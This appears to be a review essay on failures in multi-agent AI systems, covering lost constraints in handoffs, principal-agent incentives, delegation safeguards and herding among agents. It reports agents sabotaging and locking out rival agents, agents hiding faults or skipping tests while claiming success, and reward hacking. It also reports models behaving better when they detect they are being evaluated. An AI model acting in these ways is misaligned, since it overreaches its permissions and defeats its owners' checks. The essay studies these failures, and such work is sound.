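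Doubts and conditions can also disappear when agents with different jobs pass work to each other. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated sales workflow with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out this limitation, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved.

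Across the experiment, 94% of the first summaries misstated how tentative the information was, but only 2% misstated whether anyone had made a decision. In the customer database, 29% of entries contained that second error. It most often first appeared in the database's status field, perhaps because "likes the idea but hasn't approved it" doesn't fit neatly there. In 38 of 150 runs (25%), the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Later steps did correct 60 of the 96 errors that arose during handoffs.

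A request can lose its limits in the same way. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, one agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist could ask what that person was allowed to see but never did in 90 runs, and restricted information reached the person in 70 of them. When the researchers changed the software to send the person's permissions along with the request, no restricted information reached the person in 20 new runs, all with a single model.

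Wang and colleagues had similar success by storing users' instructions separately and adding them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Neither fix relies on an agent to judge which limits are worth repeating. Both work best for limits that somebody has stated clearly, and may do less to preserve the reasons behind those limits.

### Copying facts and passing on discoveries

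Strong models can pass on a message almost perfectly when they only have to copy it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) passed twelve facts about a project through six agents, each of which had to restate the whole message. Agents may find it much harder to pass on what they have had to work out for themselves. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with chains of eight agents.

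| Experiment | What the agents passed on | Length of chain | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Twelve stated facts | 6 agents | One strong model | At most 3% of facts |
| Zeng | Twelve stated facts | 6 agents | Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model | 18% to 39% of facts, depending on message format |
| Laban and colleagues | An edited document | 20 edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 25% of content |
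| Salle and colleagues | A summary of work so far | 10 summaries | Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About two of three rules |
| Liu | A 300-character note on an unfamiliar puzzle | 8 agents | Six models, including GPT-6 Astra | 19% to 48% of what a lone agent learned |

Zeng's result is close to a best case, because the agents were told to preserve every fact. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which concerns the validity of experiments on groups of models, warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make information appear more durable than it is. Zeng also cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 91% to 23% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen when each stage has to transform the material.

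Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway down each chain of small models, the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. No other fact in the message implied the right name, so later agents could not correct the error.

Liu's puzzles are small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out which settings and moves complete an operation before time runs out. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 5 for progress. A lone agent made eight attempts and remembered them all. In the chain, eight agents made one attempt each, and every agent after the first received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor. The designers had fitted the complete rules of each world into a note of that length, so the space was sufficient in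 principle.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.2 with no information. In the last four attempts, the lone agent averaged 4.6 and the chain 4.1, so about 19% of the lone agent's gain was lost in the handoffs. Weaker models lost 26% to 48%. For most models, a chain of eight agents ended up doing about as well as the lone agent had after four attempts.

Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

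| What each new attempt drew on | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of every attempt | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| The lone agent's own memory | 4.24 |

Switching to a new agent made no difference if it could read the full record. Compressing the record into 300 characters lowered the score by about 0.8, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.8. Because Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses, these drops are larger than usual. Across all 56 worlds, letting the agent writing each note see the full record recovered about 60% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

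The likely explanation is that some rules become apparent only after several attempts. An agent that has seen a lamp blink once doesn't know whether the blink matters, so it leaves it out of the note. The next agent may see the lamp blink too, but doesn't know about the earlier blink to compare it with. Consistent with this, GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing on worlds that the lone agent solved within two attempts, and lost the most on those the lone agent solved late or never. Telling agents to write better notes barely helped, but allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters helped a lot, perhaps because it left room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

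*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a more general reason. An agent has to write a summary before it knows what its successor will need, and each summary of a summary can only lose more. Agents can keep these losses from adding up by going back to the record. The shop can do this fairly easily, because its repository already keeps every change and could store the agents' logs too. Somebody would still have to make sure each agent reads the record before writing its note.

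### When the missing limit is an ethical one

If agents tend to pass on the task but leave out its limits when they summarize or assign work, a team of agents might behave worse than any of its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, tested this on 12 tasks in which making money conflicts with treating people well.

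Ten of the tasks were set in a simulated consultancy. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal to the client. The researchers based the requests on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In one request, a bank wanted more profit from lending and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who paid late fees and extended their loans.

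A single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, refused to target these people and suggested fairer products instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, along with paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work and programmers approved one another's changes. One task was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

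Language models graded the consultancy's proposals. They graded ethics using criteria adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well the agents followed their developer's standards. The researchers scored the software by running it and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, both scored from 0 to 1.

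| Setting | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. For the consultancy, part of this trade-off comes from the scoring, because the business criteria penalise proposals that replace the client's problem with a more ethical one.

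Refusals could also have created the ethics gap, since a refusal gets a top ethics score and single agents refused more often. When Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked, the gap shrank from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original 1-to-7 scale, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it.

To check the language models' grades, the researchers asked people recruited online to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so that cautious wording would earn no credit. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. The gap between single agents and organisations was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large. However, only one person rated each proposal, and the raters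 did not have to be experts in ethics.

One of the two main causes Shen and colleagues found in the agents' records was that sub-agents saw only their own part of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those asked only for financial projections or a web search generally didn't. Ma and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated customer service department. Each agent kept to its own limit on compensation payments, but in 47 of 60 runs their combined payments exceeded the company's limit for one customer.

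The other cause was that agents who objected had little influence. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal reflected the views of those who had carried on. In the software team, one programmer proposed a strategy that would maximise false stories. The reviewer had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. This kind of review would repair far fewer than 80% of ethical errors, and may make the other agents less careful if they assume someone else is checking.

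Some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes. In one news run, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but the team's code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False articles made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% from a single agent. That ranking would make sense for a list of articles that moderators need to check. The team may have confused moderation with recommendation, but readers would have seen the same false stories either way.

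With Opus 4.5, a newer model from November 2025, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, both improved by about 0.21 on ethics, so the gap stayed the same. Better models can therefore reduce the problem, but one upgrade isn't enough to show which aspect of the newer model made the difference, or why the gap didn't narrow in the news task.

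The gap was also large for Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so an organisation had less room to do worse, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in some realistic cases. Their results are a good reason to test a team as a whole before using it, even if its model behaves well alone.

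## Do agents serve the interests of whoever delegated to them?

Handoffs can lose information even when every agent is trying to help. A task can also go wrong because whoever does the work has different goals from whoever assigned it, and can hide this. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. For example, a contractor who charges by the hour earns more by taking longer to fix a bug, and a shop owner who can't read code can't tell whether the contractor is slow or the bug is hard.

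Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of delegating into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent. The agent spends money on *bonding*, a guarantee such as a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. The *residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's choices differ from those that would serve the principal best. Eliminating this loss would usually cost more in monitoring than it would save, so a sensible principal accepts some of it.

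*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to teams of language-model agents. It distinguishes *adverse selection*, which comes from information an agent hides before it gets the job, from *moral hazard*, which comes from what the agent does unseen afterwards. For example, a firm that rents out coding agents may know that they are weak at payments code and not mention it. Once hired, an agent may run half the tests and report that it ran them all. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed that a principal who can't observe effort can improve the contract by using even noisy signals of it.

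### Bonuses, checks and bonds

Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find two times in three and a $500 find otherwise. A miner who shirks makes the larger find only one time in three. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks, and the finds average $1,000. A $100 bonus for each large find can raise that average to $1,500, at an average cost to the owner of about $67. Hard work adds about $33 to the miner's expected bonus, so the bonus is enough if the miner would do the extra work for less than that.

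The owner can also use checks and penalties. Suppose an agent saves 2 by skipping the shop's tests before a release, but loses 10 if the owner finds out. If the owner checks a share $q$ of releases, and every check reveals skipped tests, the agent's average gain from skipping is

$$2 - 10q.$$

This is negative once $q$ exceeds 0.2, so an agent that cares only about its own gain runs the tests if the owner checks more than 20% of releases. If a check reveals skipped tests only half the time, the owner has to check more than 40%. Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks needed, but only if the agent has 20 to lose. A bond avoids this problem, because the agent hands over the money before it starts.

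Checks become more important as the hierarchy gets deeper. Suppose a sub-agent finds a fault in the payments code. It should tell a lead agent, which should tell the orchestrator, which should tell the owner. Each may have a reason to keep quiet, perhaps because the fault exposes its own mistake or would delay its task. If each of the three layers reports the fault half the time, independently of the others, the owner hears about it with probability

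$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{8}.$$

If the owner also directly inspects a fifth of the sub-agents' work, and an inspection always finds the fault, the owner's chance of learning about a fault rises from 12.5% to 30%. The chain alone would match that only if every layer reported about two faults in three. The layers may not be independent, though. If all three agents run on one model and ignore the same half of all faults, the owner hears about the other half, but no number of honest reports will reveal those the model rates as too minor to mention.

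### What a penalty means to software

These calculations assume that the agent cares about the 2 and the 10. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that an AI agent does, quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might be able to train agents to value having resources of their own, but Kolt warns that this could create the conflict of interest that bonuses and penalties are meant to solve.

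Penalties can still influence the company that runs an agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a company paid per token gains from long-winded answers, or from secretly using a cheaper model. It studies a contract that instead pays the company a share $\alpha$ of what the result is worth. The company then chooses a model and a number of tokens, and each extra token adds less quality than the last. The company may switch models when its share passes a threshold.

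To take invented numbers, suppose a strong model produces a result worth 100 and costs 30 to run, while a cheap model produces a result worth 70 and costs 6. The company prefers the strong model if

$$100\alpha - 30 > 70\alpha - 6,$$

which requires $\alpha$ to exceed 0.8. The strong model creates more value after costs, 70 compared with 64. But the customer would have to give up more than 80% of the result to get it, and would keep less than 20. If the customer offers 10%, the company uses the cheap model and the customer keeps 63. Under this contract, the customer is better off accepting the worse model. A reliable way to verify which model did the work would allow a better deal.

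Rewards also shape a model during training. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a loophole in how its designers score it. For example, a coding agent that earns reward whenever the tests pass may learn to weaken the tests. The saving of 2 then stands for whatever habits earned reward in training. Fining the agent once it is in use won't remove those habits unless somebody retrains the model or the agent considers possible fines when it decides what to do.

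Some models respond to payoffs described only in a prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) had models choose between keeping a reward and paying to reveal a hazard that threatened another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when doing so would leave it slightly better off, and never when it would end up slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs but still paid in 98% of the decisions where it stood to lose.

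Fable 5 behaved differently in a longer version of the game, where its partner was another model instead of a script. It paid in 56% of cases when there was no fee for revealing the hazard, and in 6% when there was a modest fee. So an owner can't calculate a safe rate of checking from the payoffs alone, even for a single model, and would need to test how the model responds in the actual job.

### Unwilling or unable?

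An agent that wrongly reports a successful test run may have skipped the tests to finish sooner, or it may have misread the output. Kolt argues that human agents often cause harm because they are poorly motivated, whereas AI agents often cause it because they lack competence. His example is a customer service agent that misstates a company's policies because it faces an unfamiliar situation.

Checks can deter an agent from shirking, but they can't make it more competent. If the agent in the release example responds to penalties, checking slightly more than one release in five stops it from skipping tests, even in releases that nobody checks. But if it botches the tests in 30% of releases because it can't do any better, the same checks leave its error rate at 30% and catch only about a fifth of the errors. The owner must then check every release that matters or find a better agent.

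Rauba and colleagues are more concerned about motives. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, and conclude that designers should treat conflicting aims as a real possibility. Some of this evidence comes from simulations designed to create a conflict, such as one in which a model learns it is about to be replaced. These simulations show that models can act against whoever delegated to them, but give little idea of how often ordinary sub-agents do.

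Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite evidence that models can sometimes detect when someone is evaluating them. That would undermine a policy of random checks, because an agent that knows when a check is coming can behave well just for the check.

Motives are hard to infer from finished work. The broken promises that Khatua and colleagues found in CooperBench look like shirking, but the agents had no obvious reason to shirk and may have lost track of their own code. A better test would give an agent the same tasks repeatedly and vary only whether it expects its work to be checked. If the work improves when it expects a check, the agent was probably already capable of better work, although the warning might also have reminded it to be careful. If the work stays the same, the agent was more likely unable to do better.

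One advantage of AI agents over human contractors is that their software can automatically record everything they do. Much of their effort therefore doesn't have to be hidden, but agents can produce records much faster than people can read them. Kolt considers monitoring by other AI agents promising, but risky because the monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch.

A principal may also benefit from delegating despite a known conflict of interest. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares this to hiring a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. Suppose the shop's owner, choosing alone, picks the best software component 60% of the time. The library agent can always identify the best component, but one time in five it recommends its own maker's product instead. If all mistakes are equally harmful,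 the owner should delegate, because the agent will choose the best component 80% of the time.

Letting the same agent decide everything would be much riskier. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent with almost perfectly aligned values, while delegating one type of decision can make sense despite substantial misalignment. Their proofs assume that both parties have consistent preferences and reason perfectly about probabilities. Real models do neither reliably, which is another reason to limit what an agent may decide.

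### Who does a sub-agent work for?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. When the library agent assigns part of its task to another agent, it becomes that agent's delegator, but the shop's owner is still the ultimate principal.

Human agents have long hired helpers, so Kolt looks to agency law for guidance, mainly to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. It defines a *subagent* as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

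An agent can normally appoint a subagent only when something the principal has said or done gives it reason to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. In the shop, this rule would probably let the library agent hire help if the owner had said, "Use whatever outside help you need." A login that happens to allow hiring would be much weaker evidence of the owner's consent.

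The analogy is limited because only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent in this legal sense. An AI agent therefore can't take on the responsibility that the law gives to whoever appoints a subagent. Some person or company behind it would have to, and it may be unclear which one. Kolt also leaves open whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well. If the library agent tells its sub-agent to keep quiet about a failed upgrade, a duty to inform the owner would require the sub-agent to report the failure directly, bypassing the three layers. In a large network, though, the owner might receive thousands of such reports and read none of them.

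Agents in a chain may also question their orders too little. Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny its *zone of indifference*. If every agent has a wide zone, a slightly harmful or mistaken request can pass through the whole chain unchallenged. In *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan et al., 2026), harmful requests succeeded more often with delegation for four of six models and less often for two, although the delegating agents were also under pressure to finish.

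### Safeguards for a chain of delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes safeguards for such chains. Suppose the shop's orchestrator wants to hire an outside company's agent to build a payment feature. The orchestrator should first divide the work until it can verify each part, for example with automated tests. The outside agent then gets only the permissions it needs for its part, and if it hires another agent, it can pass on only some of those.

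The outside company also deposits a bond with a neutral party. The work counts as accepted unless the orchestrator objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching bond. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money.

If the outside agent hires a helper, it must check the helper's work and send a signed report up the chain. The orchestrator checks whether the outside agent is competent to check such work, instead of inspecting the helper directly. The owner holds the orchestrator liable, the orchestrator holds the outside agent liable, and the outside agent seeks compensation from its helper. At certain points, which Tomašev and colleagues call *liability firebreaks*, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority.

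Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of these design proposals. The bond has a sound basis in the theory because it penalizes a company that cares about money. A signed report can still be false, since the signature proves only which agent vouched for the work. Signatures would help more after a fault is discovered, when the owner could use them to find out which layer concealed it.

Dividing a task into testable parts may make some problems harder to see. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful purpose may become apparent only when the parts are combined. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy, the agents with narrow assignments were the ones that generally raised no ethical concerns. An agent that can see the whole task should therefore review the combined result, even if every part has passed its tests.

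The safeguards also use time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt small, low-risk tasks from most of them. They also worry that users who can't afford the safeguards could end up relying on unchecked work, and suggest a minimum standard for everyone.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model had broad permissions and conflicting orders to rewrite the same system in different languages. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the system ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work.

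Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. The last column below is an inference about what each ending meant for the three users.

| Ending | What the agents did | Whose orders they could fulfil |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | One user's |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One user's |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a settlement | Depends on the settlement |
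| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out | Probably nobody's |

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The final outcomes make the newer models look more peaceful than they were. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner. Narrower permissions might have prevented the lockouts, since rewriting a program shouldn't require the power to remove other people's access.

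The agents were following their instructions too literally, not shirking, so more monitoring of effort or larger bonuses for finishing would probably have made the conflict worse. Agency law, as Kolt describes it, requires an agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. A user who wants a system rewritten in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to sabotage a colleague's work to do it. Agents that stopped and asked for a human to intervene, as they did in many of the truces, came closest to what the law would expect of a person.

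The agents that lost a tournament, by contrast, abandoned their users' instructions without asking, like a lawyer who settles a case without consulting the client. The 98% figure therefore measures how often the agents made peace, not how often they served their users. Anthropic doesn't say in what share of the truces an agent abandoned its user's instructions.

All the agents were Claude models, and the three orders could not all be fulfilled, so the experiment tells us little about how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. Anthropic also reports no version in which users told the agents what to do if they met a rival. An instruction to stop and ask might have prevented much of the fighting, at least with models that follow it.

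## Why do many agents make the same mistake at once?

Agents can all serve their owners faithfully and still make the same mistake. Suppose the online shop grows to 100 agents, and most of them start using a payments component with a security flaw. Perhaps the first few agents chose it and the rest followed. This would be an *information cascade*, in which each agent follows earlier choices and disregards its own evidence. Or perhaps each agent chose it independently, because they all run on a model that overrates it or all read the same misleading guide. This would be a *correlated failure*, in which many agents make the same error because of something they share.

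A remedy for a cascade may not fix a correlated failure, and vice versa, so it matters which one occurred. The owner could find out by running the agents again without letting them see one another's choices. Most would now choose the sound component if the mistake came from a cascade, but would repeat the mistake if it was a correlated failure. Rerunning the agents with one another's choices visible also helps, because a cascade depends on which agents choose first and can go a different way each time, while a shared bias keeps producing the same mistake.

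### How a cascade forms

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which sensible people make a mistake by following a few others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews these models and the research that followed.

In the simplest version, agents choose in turn between two components, A and B. Exactly one is sound, and at the start each is equally likely to be the sound one. Each agent runs its own test, which identifies the sound component two times in three. The agent also sees what earlier agents chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own test.

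A test is right twice as often as it is wrong, so a result in favour of A doubles the odds that A is sound, and a result in favour of B halves them.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so its choice reveals the result.
2. The second agent can work out the first one's result. If its own test agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it goes by its own test. Either way, its choice reveals its result too.
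3. Suppose the first two agents both chose A. The third knows that two tests favour A, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If its own test favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, but A is still the better bet. It chooses A whatever its test shows.
4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A anyway, so it learns nothing from that choice. It is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it.

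If the first two agents choose differently, their results cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise disagree. The probability $w$ of ending up in a wrong cascade is therefore

$$w = \frac{1}{9} + \frac{4}{9}\,w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure. After ten agents have chosen, a cascade has started in about 98% of cases, and the choices of the next 90 then add no evidence. If all 100 agents posted their test results instead of their choices, most results would favour the wrong component in fewer than one case in a thousand.

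An agent in a cascade is still less likely to be wrong than one on its own, which would be wrong a third of the time. Each agent is right to follow the others, but doing so hides its own evidence from later agents. The group therefore benefits when agents give some extra weight to their own tests. If agents settled ties by tossing a coin instead of trusting their own tests, a wrong cascade would form 2/7 of the time, because the toss would obscure the second agent's result.

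Cascades are also fragile. Ninety agents may have chosen A, but everyone can work out that only two test results support the choice. If the owner publishes one new result in favour of B, the next agent whose own test favours B will choose B.

A slightly better-informed agent can do harm by going first. If the first agent's test is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second agent defers to it, and so do all the others. The group is then wrong 32% of the time instead of about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which avoids this problem. A team that mixes strong and weak models could similarly have the weaker models answer first.

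Banerjee's model shows that cascades can occur even when agents have more than two options. Each agent picks a point on a line, and only one point earns a reward. Some agents have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. Copying another agent's choice exactly is therefore better than picking a point near it, so a wrong choice can still spread to everyone.

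### Do language-model agents behave this way?

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents that follow a particular protocol for updating their beliefs will eventually all take the same action, whatever they observe. Ordinary agents may not follow that protocol, so the proof may not apply to them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) replicated a human experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to join a queue for a product. Some models with inside knowledge didn't act on it reliably, so later agents could learn little from their choices, whereas the cascade model assumes that early choices reveal what the agents know.

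Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding among investors in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Language-model agents relied mainly on their private information and followed the market less than people do. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd. This fits the model of herding, because following is often the most profitable choice for an individual.

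*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents can herd. It adapts the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some people saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, to see whether the same songs would become hits in every world.

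Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and presented them as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

The agents worked under three conditions:

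- In the independent condition, agents saw no counts, and the titles appeared in random order. Each model had one such world, with 1,440 agents.
- Under weak influence, agents saw the counts, but the order was still random. Each model had eight worlds of 720 agents.
- Under strong influence, the most recommended songs also came first. Each model again had eight worlds of 720.

There were 168,480 agents in total, across 13 models. Five were reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other eight ranged from GPT-4o to the very small Gemma 3 4B. Several developers have since released stronger models.

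Visible counts concentrated recommendations on fewer songs. The Gini coefficient of the recommendations is 0 when every song gets an equal share and close to 1 when one song gets everything. Averaged over the 13 models, it rose from 0.45 without counts to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence.

The counts also made it hard to predict which songs would win. Let $p_j(i)$ be song $i$'s share of the recommendations in world $j$. *Unpredictability* is the average of

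$$|p_j(i) - p_k(i)|$$

over all songs and all pairs of worlds. Without counts, a song's share differed by only about 0.3 percentage points between two random halves of the agents. Under strong influence, it differed by 2.4 points between worlds, which is more than the 2.1% that an average song receives. A shared preference for certain songs can't explain this, because it would favour the same songs in every world.

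The table compares the agents with the people in the original experiment. The last two rows are correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Measure | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient without counts | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Increase under weak influence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Increase under strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Songs' shares under strong influence, compared with shares without counts | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
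| First 30 participants' choices, compared with everyone's later choices, under strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Whether agents herd more than people depends on the model and the measure. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from their independent choices, but most of them were also reasoning models, so it is hard to tell whether capability or reasoning made the difference.

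Early choices had a lasting effect even with the better models. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' popularity without counts barely predicted it (0.118). For GPT-5, the two figures were 0.89 and 0.82.

People were also better at recovering from a poor start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking of the songs. Among people, the later half matched that ranking better in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, for example, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. Each world stopped after 720 agents, so they might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

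Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough. People heard the songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so an agent that follows the crowd isn't necessarily making a mistake. The agents had to choose from 48 titles before reading any lyrics, and the counts may have been the most useful clue they had. Hansen and Lee's investors started with private evidence, which might be why they herded less.

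The comparison between conditions is more reliable because each model had the same songs and instructions throughout. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support from a different task. It was able to predict cascades in a network by measuring how a single agent responds to its contacts.

The first row of the table shows a separate problem. Even when they saw no counts, agents concentrated their recommendations much more than people did. The size of the gap means little because the songs and tasks differed, but influence can't have caused it.

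### A hundred votes that count as three

A shared cause makes agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose $n$ agents vote on whether a change to the code is safe, and $r$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If $r$ is 0, one agent's error says nothing about another's. If $r$ is 1, they always err together. When each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the votes has variance

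$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With 100 agents and a correlation of $r = 0.3$, the effective size is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding 900 more agents barely changes it, because the effective size cannot exceed $1/r$.

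Correlations of this size are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, but would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have been worth four to six independent votes.

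*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models by having each one pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, using five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
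| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All six and the five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

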